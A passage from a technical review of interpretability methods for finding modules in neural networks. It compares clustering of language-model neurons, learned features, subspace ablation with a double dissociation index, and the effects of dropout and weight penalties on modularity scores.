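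The search looks only at the last token of each text, so it misses groups whose members work at different positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and others may add them at the equals sign. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured how common this is in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. In more than half of the cases they examined, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token. This was less common in later layers, so looking only at the last token is probably most limiting in the early layers.

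The Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at each value of γ, so a neuron with two functions will be missing from one of the groups it belongs in. Pooling six divisions reduces this problem, because the neuron can be grouped with different neurons in each.

The method's failure to find small groups for the other 90% of texts is not evidence that none exist. It may have had too few relevant texts, given the right neurons low scores, or split them up. The 10.3% figure is specific to this procedure and this mix of texts, and could change with a different mix.

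### Clustering by topic, skill or role

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models by the texts that activate them. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped whole weight matrices by the skills they support. ADAG groups a language model's neurons by the role they play in answering one kind of question.

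| Study | What it clusters | What puts two items together | Did the researchers ablate the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Influential neurons | They influence the same predictions | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | All feedforward neurons, along with the texts | They are active on the same texts | No |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | They matter for the same skills | No, they retrained them |
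| Arora and colleagues | Influential neurons on one kind of question | They have the same causes and effects | Yes |

#### Dividing up every neuron

Yu and colleagues used 7,000 texts from seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation. They recorded how active each neuron was on each text, relative to its own average, and divided the neurons and the texts into K matched sets at the same time. The aim is to maximise ξ × B. The first factor, ξ, is the average activity of neurons on the texts matched with them. The second rewards balance:

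B = K / Σ 1/(|Uₖ| × |Sₖ|),

where |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in set k. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to its best set, then one text at a time, and repeats until nothing moves.

In the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, a simple classifier identified a new text's category 82.4% of the time from the activity of 15 groups alone. The best standard clustering method reached 79.1%, and guessing would give 14%. The groups also looked sensible. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming group at K = 10 corresponded to separate groups for debugging and for systems programming at K = 20.

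This shows that the groups' activity carries information about the category, but a network can carry information that it never uses, as Antverg and Belinkov found with probes. The researchers did not switch the groups off, so they did not show that the model needs its "mathematics" neurons for mathematics. Their method scored about twice as high as K-means on ξ × B in the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups, but it was the only method designed to maximise ξ × B.

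The group sizes are also little evidence of the sizes of the model's real functions, because the balance term made the groups almost equal. With five groups in the largest model, which has about 530,000 feedforward neurons, B was 145.2 million, and five equal groups would give 148.5 million. The method also cannot represent neurons that belong to no group or to several.

#### Grouping weight matrices by skill

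Bhandari and colleagues studied Llama 2 and two models built from it. They asked ChatGPT which of 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory or empathy, a model would need to answer questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. Then they pruned each model separately for each dataset and recorded what share of each weight matrix remained. Combining the two sets of results links skills to matrices and, through the matrices, to one another.

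The skills fell into groups, but these groups did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. For all three models and every level of pruning, the adjusted Rand index comparing the two groupings was between −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance. However, different groups of matrices were linked to different mixes of skills.

The researchers tested the groups of matrices by retraining one group on datasets that matched its skills while leaving the rest of the model fixed. The weights changed more than when they retrained randomly chosen matrices, but accuracy was no better, and retraining the whole model worked best. They conclude that knowledge is spread widely across these models.

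The test is less decisive than it sounds because the "random" matrices may have been able to do much the same job as those in the group. They were of the same type and came from only one or two layers away. Each weight matrix in a model of this size also contains between 17 and 45 million weights, and clustering matrices cannot separate small groups of neurons that share one matrix, as several do in Llama-3.1-8B.

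#### Grouping neurons by cause and effect

Arora and colleagues start with a set of related questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they keep the neurons that contribute more than a small threshold to the model's five most likely answers. They describe each neuron by two lists: how much each word of the question contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each possible answer.

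To compare two neurons, they calculate the similarity u between the neurons' input lists and the similarity d between their output lists. They set negative values to zero, take the harmonic mean, 2ud/(u + d), and average it over the questions in which both neurons appear. If u is 0.9 and d is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if both their causes and their effects are similar. In the four-unit layer where no two units share both an input and an output, every pair would score zero.

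Spectral clustering then divided the neurons into 64 groups. Using the harmonic mean almost never put neurons with opposite effects in the same group, while 10.3% of the within-group pairs from K-means had opposite effects. The groups were only weakly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score compares each neuron's closeness to its own group with its closeness to the nearest other group.

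The ablations are the most persuasive evidence. The intact model answers the Dallas question with Austin, at 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", Austin fell to 52.7% and Oklahoma rose to 22.1%, as if the model had lost the information about which state Dallas is in. When they switched off a group that promotes the names of capitals, the answer became Texas, at 93.4%, so the model still identified the state but no longer gave its capital. Switching off this second group also changed the answer to a question about Los Angeles from Sacramento to California.

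The state groups were less consistent. Switching off the group for Los Angeles and California left Sacramento at 89.1%, so either other neurons supply the state or the group is incomplete. Only three of the 25 groups involved in the Dallas question lowered Austin below 94% when removed alone. Some of the others may be redundant with one another, but removing groups one at a time can't show this. The researchers compare the groups with one another and not with random sets of the same size. Shilov and colleagues include that control, as does Xu in his tests on attention heads.

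ADAG finds steps in a calculation, which the search over ten million texts is not designed to separate. But ADAG requires someone to choose the questions, and it is slower. The researchers processed 10,000 arithmetic questions in about six hours on four graphics processors. At that rate, ten million would take about 250 days.

### Neurons or learned features

All the groupings above rest on the assumption that a neuron is a sensible unit to cluster. For several years, most researchers who traced computations in language models doubted this because they saw neurons that responded to several unrelated things. They used learned features instead, such as those of sparse autoencoders.

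The case for learned features is partly geometric. A layer can store more concepts than it has neurons if few of them occur at once. Suppose two neurons store three concepts as these pairs of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose a language model represents three concepts, A, B and C, as three directions in the activations of two neurons. The neurons in Llama and Qwen models can have negative activations, unlike the ReLU units of the digit classifier. A later layer can detect A by reading neuron 1 and ignoring negative values, and it can detect B and C with similar weighted sums. But neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and switching off neuron 2 makes B and C identical. No grouping of whole neurons gives each concept its own group, because there are three concepts and only two neurons. A sparse autoencoder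 could in principle recover the three directions as three features.

Learned features have also worked at scale. Shilov and colleagues describe a search by Marks and colleagues (2025) as a close forerunner of their own. The earlier search found thousands of circuits (the parts of a model's computation that produce given behaviours) made of sparse-autoencoder features, without a list of behaviours. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which features with related meanings formed clusters.

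The main objection to sparse autoencoders is that they learn to reproduce a layer's activations, not the computation that uses them. Transcoders, a later design, learn to imitate what a layer computes. Both are approximations, so a circuit built from them may partly describe the approximation rather than the model. Neurons, by contrast, are already part of the model, so they need no extra training and can be switched off exactly.

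*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* revived the case for neurons in 2026. It compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are". Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of features, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire, provided short descriptions that predict when neurons in a Qwen model are strongly active. Their colleague Nick Cammarata has proposed that many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses have a common origin in repeated generalisation across related patterns.

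Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers used to choose and interpret neurons. They often looked at the texts on which a neuron was most active, but in a comparison by Shilov and colleagues, activation alone did no better than shuffled groups. Arora and colleagues found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity less and less well, so a researcher who read only the words around a peak in activity could easily miss its cause.

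The evidence for neurons is still narrow. Shilov, Tigges and Cammarata all work or have worked with Goodfire, and the same four people wrote *ADAG* and the paper on sparse circuits. Subject–verb agreement is also a common task with an exact answer, the kind of task for which small groups of neurons seem most likely. Shilov and colleagues did not run their tests on learned features, so their 10.3% figure cannot show whether neurons or features are the better unit. A search for groups of neurons would also miss structures like the one in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, where two tasks had separate subspaces but not separate units.

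A group of neurons and a direction may sometimes describe the same thing. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their groups repeatedly strengthen one or two shared directions across layers. Feucht and colleagues found their addition neurons by learning a subspace and then choosing the neurons whose output weights pointed into it. In such cases, the direction describes what the layer adds through those neurons.

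A fair comparison of neurons and features would run the three ablation tests on the same texts, with equal numbers of neurons and features, and count the autoencoder's reconstruction error against the features. Without such a comparison, neurons are a reasonable first choice for frequent, exact tasks such as grammar and formatting, because ablating them is exact and requires no training. The case for features is stronger for topics and abstract concepts. Groups that promote a topic's vocabulary made up 9% of the groups Shilov and colleagues classified but accounted for only 3% of the covered texts.

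## What to do when no groups of neurons appear

If clustering finds no useful groups of neurons, two jobs may still occupy separate subspaces of a layer's activity. For example, one job may depend on the sum of two activations and the other on their difference. To find these subspaces, researchers have to look for directions in the layer's activity instead of sets of neurons.

### Two signals across two units

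Suppose a layer of two units carries two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, rotated by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and h₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Each unit mixes both signals in equal parts. This causes no difficulty for the next layer, which can rotate the activations back with two weighted sums:

s₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and s₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, ablating units and ablating directions have very different effects on the recovered signals:

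| Ablation | h₁ | h₂ | Recovered s₁ | Recovered s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2.12 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Direction of s₁ | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction of s₂ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

Switching off either unit corrupts both signals, while removing a direction erases one signal and leaves the other exactly as it was.

The activations alone may not be enough to determine which rotation to use. If both signals follow normal distributions with the same variance, every rotation of h₁ and h₂ gives two independent signals, but only one gives s₁ and s₂, up to order and sign. Researchers therefore have to name the two jobs they want to separate and use examples of each to find the directions.

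### Task variance

The best-known negative result about modules in networks that learn many tasks came from a measure of single units. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 short tasks modelled on animal experiments. A unit's task variance is the variance of its activation across the conditions of one task, such as different stimulus directions. To compare two tasks, A and B, they calculated each unit's fractional task variance:

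FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

A unit that varies only during task A scores 1, one that varies only during task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the unit's variance is three times as large in A as in B.

Yang and colleagues also clustered units by their task variances. The number of clusters depended mainly on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's summed input into its activation. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive. Most networks with ReLU or softplus units had more than five clusters. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1. About 80% of the networks that used tanh, or a version of it with negative outputs set to zero, had two clusters, the fewest the algorithm could return.

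Yang and colleagues reported that the units in their tanh networks did not cluster, and suggested analysing the activity of the whole population in such networks. Saha and colleagues describe this as a conclusion that tanh networks lack modular structure, which is a broader claim than Yang and colleagues made.

Task variance cannot detect the rotated signals. If only s₁ varies during task A and only s₂ varies during task B, with equal variance, both units have an FTV of 0 and look unspecialised, although the two tasks use perpendicular directions.

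The measure is still in use. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* combines it with k-means to group the units of networks trained on five tasks, and reports one cluster active in all the tasks and others that specialise in one or two. That search also required at least two clusters, so it could not have returned a single undivided population.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues proposed testing for modules at three levels. At each level, they multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks: one for job A, one for job B, and a residual for everything else. The levels differ in which kinds of matrix they allow for Q.

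- A permutation only reorders the units. If it succeeds, separate sets of neurons do the two jobs.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space without changing lengths or angles. If it succeeds, the jobs occupy perpendicular directions.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so it can separate directions that are not perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it, so the strictest level that works describes how the network arranges the two jobs.

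A rotation may not be enough. Suppose two units have activations h₁ = s₁ + 0.6s₂ and h₂ = 0.8s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the signals. The directions in which the two signals move the activations are 53 degrees apart rather than 90, so no rotation can recover both signals. Other linear combinations of the activations can, since s₁ = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and s₂ = 1.25h₂.

This map stretches some directions twice as much as others, so its condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, is 2. A rotation has a condition number of 1. The researchers cap this number because without a cap, the map might magnify tiny differences in activity that hardly matter to the network.

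#### Training the map

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. One readout must produce the correct outputs for task A from block A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from block B. Q is a permutation, which can't change gradually, so they train a table of fractional assignments and round it to the nearest true permutation at the end.

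This objective rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task, but it does not penalise a block for also containing information about the other task. However, every 100 passes the researchers run an approximate ablation test, and they keep the version of Q that produces the most selective damage. The final test is therefore not fully independent of the training, although it uses new trials.

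#### Ablating a subspace

To ablate block A, they multiply the activations by Q, set the coordinates in block A to zero, and multiply by Q⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. They repeat this at every time step of the task, then measure accuracy on 500 new trials per task.

The method has the same problems as zero ablation. Removing a direction can also produce activations that the network could never reach. The −0.71 in the example is one, since a softplus unit's output is always positive.

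#### The double dissociation index

Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and let c₁ and c₂ be the drops on each task when the other task's block is missing. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

The score subtracts the larger of the two unintended effects from the smaller of the two intended effects, so one good ablation can't make up for a bad one.

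One set of networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal that indicated which to report. Their average accuracies were:

| Ablation | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.026 and 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is high for a task with two possible answers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the index could reach only about 0.37 if ablation reduced the network to guessing. Indices from tasks with different guessing rates are therefore not directly comparable. The index is also cut off at zero, so it doesn't show how badly a separation failed.

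### Softplus and tanh networks

The main comparison used networks of 256 recurrent units trained on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 study. In the Anti task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and has to report the direction of the stronger one. Saha and colleagues chose this pair because the tasks share no computational requirements. The index for each level was:

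| Level | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right 20% of the time. This chance accuracy would limit the index to about 0.8.

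In the softplus networks, 74% of units had an FTV beyond ±0.5, and switching off units ranked by FTV separated the tasks well. In the tanh networks, only 30% of units were that specialised, and no assignment of whole units separated the tasks. A rotation recovered a clear double dissociation from the same tanh networks, and a linear map did somewhat better.

Every rotation is a linear map, so in principle the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks must come from imperfect training or noisy measurement, so small differences between levels mean little.

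Rotation does not always reveal modularity. In the motion and colour networks, which also had tanh units, both reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. A linear map with 15 dimensions per block gave an average index of 0.277 over ten networks. A researcher who tried only reordering and rotation would have concluded that these networks were not modular.

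A direction that predicts a signal may not be one the network depends on. In the same networks, an older method used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. That direction accounted for 77% of the variance in the evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Affecting performance on the task required removing a block of many dimensions.

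#### Why the activation function matters

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already argued that tanh networks contain clusters that aren't aligned with individual units. They trained networks on 15 tasks and compared how similarly the units varied in different task phases. The phases grouped in much the same way in tanh networks as in networks with positive units, even though the tanh units were not specialised.

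Driscoll and colleagues' explanation is that a network keeps calculations from interfering by placing them in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if the products of their entries, unit by unit, add up to zero. When no activation can be negative, each product must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. Tanh units can use patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular but share both units. Units with non-negative activations could achieve a similar effect by varying around a high baseline, but Driscoll and colleagues also penalised high activity during training, which discourages a high baseline.

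This can't be the whole explanation, because the cut-off version of tanh is never negative either, yet most of the networks that used it in the 2019 study had only two clusters. Yang and colleagues pointed instead to saturation, the ceiling on a tanh unit's activation, but left the reason open. None of their plain recurrent networks with either kind of tanh unit learned all 20 tasks, so their evidence on both kinds comes from a more complex, gated design.

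### Content and style in image networks

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained image and language models. For images, the two properties were content (the objects and their layout) and style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). They redrew 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in the other.

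The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with its content and 99 with its style. For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the number of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by the number in the content block. The content ratio is the reverse, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, an image transformer, the ratios were:

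| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Directions specialise in content or style and individual coordinates clearly don't, but the separation is less complete than the ratios suggest. With the linear map, the nearest neighbour in the style block had the same content 69% as often as the nearest neighbour in the content block. The content block mixed the two less, since its nearest neighbour had the same style only 14% as often as the style block's did.

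Most of the other image networks gave similar results, but the ResNets did not separate well at any level. In language models, the researchers tested for a separation between grammar and meaning by checking whether each block retrieved sentences with the same grammatical template or paraphrases. Reordering again did worst. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the linear map isolated grammar better than rotation did, and isolated meaning about as well.

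None of these image and language results comes from ablation. According to the paper's abstract, content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the methods section describes only retrieval for these models. Retrieval, like a probe, shows only what information a block contains. The researchers suggest removing the content block and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures. Until someone runs that experiment, only the recurrent network results support the claim that different blocks do different jobs, while the image and language results show that the blocks contain different information.

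### Could the map create the separation?

A linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and even a rotation has 32,640, so training it might produce a split that reflects the map more than the network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this.

For each of ten motion and colour networks, the researchers made 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.261 for the trained maps. This is a weak control, because a few random directions out of 256 would seldom carry enough of either task for their removal to affect performance. It rules out stretching alone as the cause of the higher index, but it does not rule out training as the cause.

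They also retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers, and the index averaged 0.010. For Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels lowered the ratios to about 1. These controls are stronger because they don't restrict training. But shuffled answers are unrelated to the activity of any network, modular or not, so these controls can't show what the method would do when a network performs two real tasks in an entangled way.

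Pairs of tasks that share a calculation come closer to that case. DM1 requires the network to compare stimuli, as do a version with a delay and another in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. The researchers took the best index across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, which favors a flexible map. That index was still at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

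A similar attempt on images failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category. This was the correct result, because the exact content determines the category. A more demanding test would use two properties that could be separate but that a particular network is known to combine.

The controls therefore make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the separations, but they leave three gaps:

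- The random maps and shuffled answers were not tried on the Anti and DM1 networks. The rotation result there is the safest, because a rotation can't magnify weak directions.
- Some maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers around 10,000. In two dimensions, that much stretching could separate directions only 0.01 degrees apart. The separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers, so it doesn't depend on these extreme maps.
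- The researchers did not test untrained image or language models. Content and style are already different properties of the picture, so a network with random weights might pass on enough of both for a trained map to separate them.

### What directions cost

Unlike neurons, directions have to be found by training, which needs examples of two jobs chosen in advance. The method therefore can't discover a job that nobody thought of, whereas the search through ten million texts in Llama-3.1-8B could. It also divides activity by task, although a module may serve several tasks. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks reuse the same patterns of activity whenever tasks need the same calculation, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus, even when the network has units to spare. A map trained to separate two such tasks would fail and provide no information about the module they share.

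The residual is another complication, because removing it from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points. Neither block is therefore sufficient for its task on its own. Saha and colleagues have so far separated only two tasks at a time, and they leave open whether the method extends to more.

Directions are also less convenient to edit than groups of neurons. To delete a direction, an engineer has to replace the next layer's weights W with WQ⁻¹PQ, where P sets the unwanted coordinates to zero. Every neuron stays, so the network doesn't shrink as it would if a group of neurons were deleted. The map Q can also be large. For one layer of 14,336 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, it would have about 206 million entries.

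### When to stop at neurons

It makes sense to test whole units first and move to directions only if ablating units fails. In the softplus networks, ranking units by a simple variance measure gave 0.59 and a trained rotation gave 0.73. For most purposes that gain isn't worth giving up modules that anyone can list, inspect and delete. In the tanh networks, the same two methods gave 0.00 and 0.37, which clearly justifies moving to directions.

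Before training a map, researchers can also check whether the units' responses cluster at all. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* does this with recordings from two brain regions. It describes each neuron by 16 numbers, its responses to four kinds of trial at four moments. If neurons mixed the task's variables at random, these profiles would point evenly in all directions, but in both regions they differed significantly from random profiles (p < 0.001). The same recordings contained subspaces that the brain reused at different points in the task, so finding a useful subspace is no reason to assume that the neurons are unspecialised.

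The choice of unit also matters. For language models, Saha and colleagues averaged the penultimate layer's output over all the words of a sentence. The coordinates of that output are probably those of the residual stream, which many neurons add to, rather than the feedforward neurons that Shilov and colleagues clustered. An activation function acts separately on each feedforward neuron but not on each residual stream coordinate, so a network is somewhat more likely to use single neurons than single coordinates. The failure of reordering in Pythia and GPT-2 is therefore a good reason to look for directions in the residual stream, but researchers can still reasonably look for groups of feedforward neurons.

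## Comparing modularity between training procedures

Researchers apply clustering, shuffle tests and ablations to one trained network at a time. To find out whether dropout or a weight penalty makes networks more modular, they have to compare many networks that differ only in training procedure.

### What to hold equal

Comparing modularity between training procedures requires networks with the same architecture, because the n-cut (the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group, summed over groups) depends on the number and size of the layers. The comparison must also use the same modularity measure and the same number of groups for each network.

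Networks being compared should also match in accuracy, because the score changes as a network learns. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 random images, networks without dropout ended with n-cuts 0.41 below those of their shuffled copies, and networks with dropout only 0.16 below. Dropout had mainly stopped the networks from memorising the labels, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that dropout makes networks less modular. On real digits, dropout widens the gap.

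Differences in training time are an easily overlooked confound. Filan and colleagues measured each network before and after pruning, but the networks continued to train while they were being pruned. Their fully connected networks trained for 20 passes through the data before pruning and 20 more during it, so the pruned networks had trained for twice as long. A control group trained for 40 passes without pruning would separate the effect of pruning from that of extra training.

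Each network needs its own null model, because a training procedure can change the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. Filan and colleagues trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruned them, and measured their n-cut, which is lower when there is less weight between groups. Networks trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 4.70, compared with 0.74 for shuffled copies. Networks trained with dropout averaged 6.34, compared with 7.98 for shuffled copies. The L1 networks therefore had far more weight between groups than a random arrangement of the same weights, while the dropout networks had less, even though the L1 networks had the lower n-cut.

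The modularity score Q is the share of similarity within groups minus the share expected by chance. Sparse random graphs have a higher Q than dense ones, so a training procedure that removes connections can raise the Q of a network's graph without creating any groups.

A relative score can also mislead on its own, because it changes when the shuffled copies change. In digit classifiers that had not yet been pruned, dropout widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies mostly by raising the copies' average n-cut from 10.17 to 10.30, while the networks' own average fell only from 10.02 to 9.97.

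### Dropout with seven groups

The clearest comparison uses pruned digit classifiers. Filan and colleagues trained ten with dropout and ten without, divided each network's units into seven groups, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies of itself.

| | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean n-cut of trained networks | 4.556 | 4.222 |
| Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | 4.710 | 4.712 |
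| Standard deviation of shuffled copies | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Distance below the copies | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Distance in standard deviations | 5.9 | 21.3 |
| Test accuracy | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The copies have almost the same average in both columns, so the difference comes from the trained networks. Dropout reduced the average share of connection weight that leaves a group from 65% to 60%.

The distances in standard deviations come from averages over ten networks, so they don't describe every network. The n-cuts of the networks without dropout had a standard deviation of 0.052, and a network that far above the mean would be about 4 standard deviations below its copies instead of 6. Still, all 20 networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their copies.

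Those distances also don't test whether dropout has an effect. That test compares the difference of 0.334 between the two groups of networks with the variation between networks trained in the same way. The difference is about 17 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The number of groups matters little here, as long as there are more than two. With dropout, the distance below the copies rises from 2.1% to 9.8% for four groups and from 3.5% to 9.9% for ten.

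Copies that kept the dropout networks' pattern of connections had much lower n-cuts than fully shuffled copies, so part of the effect comes from which connections survive pruning.

### Dropout, weight penalties and pruning

The same procedures have different effects in other architectures. The table gives average n-cuts for 12 groups, with the average for shuffled copies in brackets. "Passed" is the number of networks, out of five, with a lower n-cut than all 50 of their copies.

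| Network | Training | Before pruning | Passed | After pruning | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | Ordinary | 10.02 (10.17) | 5 | 8.88 (9.18) | 5 |
| | Dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 5 | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 |
| | L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 0 | 10.06 (2.72) | 0 |
| | L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 1 | 8.34 (8.60) | 3 |
| Small convolutional (MNIST) | Ordinary | 10.69 (10.67) | 0 | 10.46 (10.03) | 0 |
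| | Dropout | 10.69 (10.70) | 0 | 10.27 (10.07) | 0 |
| | L1 | 10.31 (5.30) | 0 | 9.31 (3.05) | 0 |
| | L2 | 8.05 (10.25) | 5 | 10.75 (9.76) | 0 |
| VGG (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.19 (3.82) | 0 | 8.13 (3.60) | 0 |
| | Dropout | 8.84 (8.28) | 0 | 6.34 (7.98) | 5 |
| | L1 | 5.29 (2.07) | 0 | 4.70 (0.74) | 0 |
| | L2 | 8.55 (2.10) | 0 | 8.70 (1.73) | 0 |
| | Dropout and L2 | 8.36 (8.25) | 1 | 6.14 (7.99) | 4 |

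Dropout has a clear effect in fully connected networks, on both digit and clothing images. In small convolutional networks, it makes almost no difference before pruning. In VGG, dropout gives a higher n-cut than ordinary training before pruning and a much lower one afterwards.

**An L1 penalty** lowers the n-cut before pruning in every architecture, but none of the L1 networks in the table passed the shuffle test, probably because their shuffled copies had broken into nearly separate pieces. L1 networks did pass on a task without images, in which Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks to calculate 512 polynomials of two numbers, all built from the same nine terms. Three of the five networks trained with an L1 penalty passed before pruning, and all five passed afterwards.

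An L2 penalty has the least consistent effects. For small convolutional networks, it produced the widest gap in the table before pruning, but the gap had reversed by the end. For fully connected networks, Filan and colleagues write that L2 does not promote absolute clusterability (a low n-cut on its own) after pruning, but their average n-cut is lower with L2 (8.34) than without it (8.88). They also retrained these networks whenever the n-cut came out near zero, so I would not put much weight on the difference.

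Pruning lowers the n-cut of fully connected networks and widens the gap between them and their shuffled copies, unless the networks are trained with an L1 penalty. In small convolutional networks with ordinary training or dropout, pruning also lowers the n-cut, but it lowers the n-cut of the shuffled copies more. A researcher who looked only at the n-cut would therefore conclude that pruning promotes groups in both architectures.

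No procedure widened the gap in all three architectures. The evidence suggests that dropout widened it in fully connected networks and that dropout combined with pruning widened it in VGG, but it doesn't support a general rule.

### Tasks with separate parts

If groups form because parts of a network compute different things, a task with separate parts should produce clearer groups. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits squeezed side by side. In the "same" version, both digits are equal and the network has to name that digit. In the "different" version, the digits are unrelated and the network has to give the last digit of their sum, so recognising each half separately would help.

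For pruned fully connected networks trained on digits, the gap between the network's n-cut and the n-cut of its shuffled copies rose from 0.11 in the "same" version to 0.72 in the "different" version. For clothing images, the gap rose only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the n-cut was higher in the "different" version. Accuracy also fell, from 99.5% to 94.0% for digits and from 94.7% to 72.4% for clothing, so the task's structure is not the only thing that changed.

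In a further experiment, the researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. They expected the mixture to give lower n-cuts than either dataset alone, as it should if separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of input. But without dropout, the two kinds of mixture averaged 7.96 and 8.26, between the averages for lines (7.36) and digits (8.88).

### The sweep of 249 networks

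Lange and colleagues varied both the type and the strength of regularisation. They used nine strengths of L2 penalty from 0.00001 to 0.1, seven strengths of L1 penalty from 0.00001 to 0.01, and 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%. The L1 and dropout networks were also trained with the weakest L2 penalty. The researchers discarded the 21 least accurate networks, all very strongly regularised, and compared Q in the other 249.

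They had made four predictions beforehand, and all four were at least partly wrong.

| Prediction | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q | It spreads each function over many units | Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did |
| L2 hardly changes Q | The penalty stays the same if the weights are rotated, but groups of units do not | L2 raised Q |
| L1 raises Q | It removes connections between parts of the network | The effect was surprisingly weak and similar to that of L2 |
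| All similarity measures behave alike | They describe the same units | Trends differed between measures, and upstream and downstream measures gave different groups |

The L1 and L2 results may be similar because the two penalties left about the same share of weights close to zero. Dropout had the strongest effect on upstream measures, such as correlation, and a stronger effect in the first hidden layer than in the second.

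The claim that dropout had the largest effect depends on the ranges the researchers chose, since a dropout rate of 70% and an L1 penalty of 0.01 have no common scale. They also kept networks with any accuracy above 80%. Comparing the procedures at strengths that reduce accuracy by the same amount would be fairer. But dropout was expected to lower Q, and no choice of range would explain why dropout raised Q so much.

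#### Why dropout creates near-copies

Dropout raised the modularity score Q but barely changed the number of groups. From this, Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units within each group behave like near-copies of one another.

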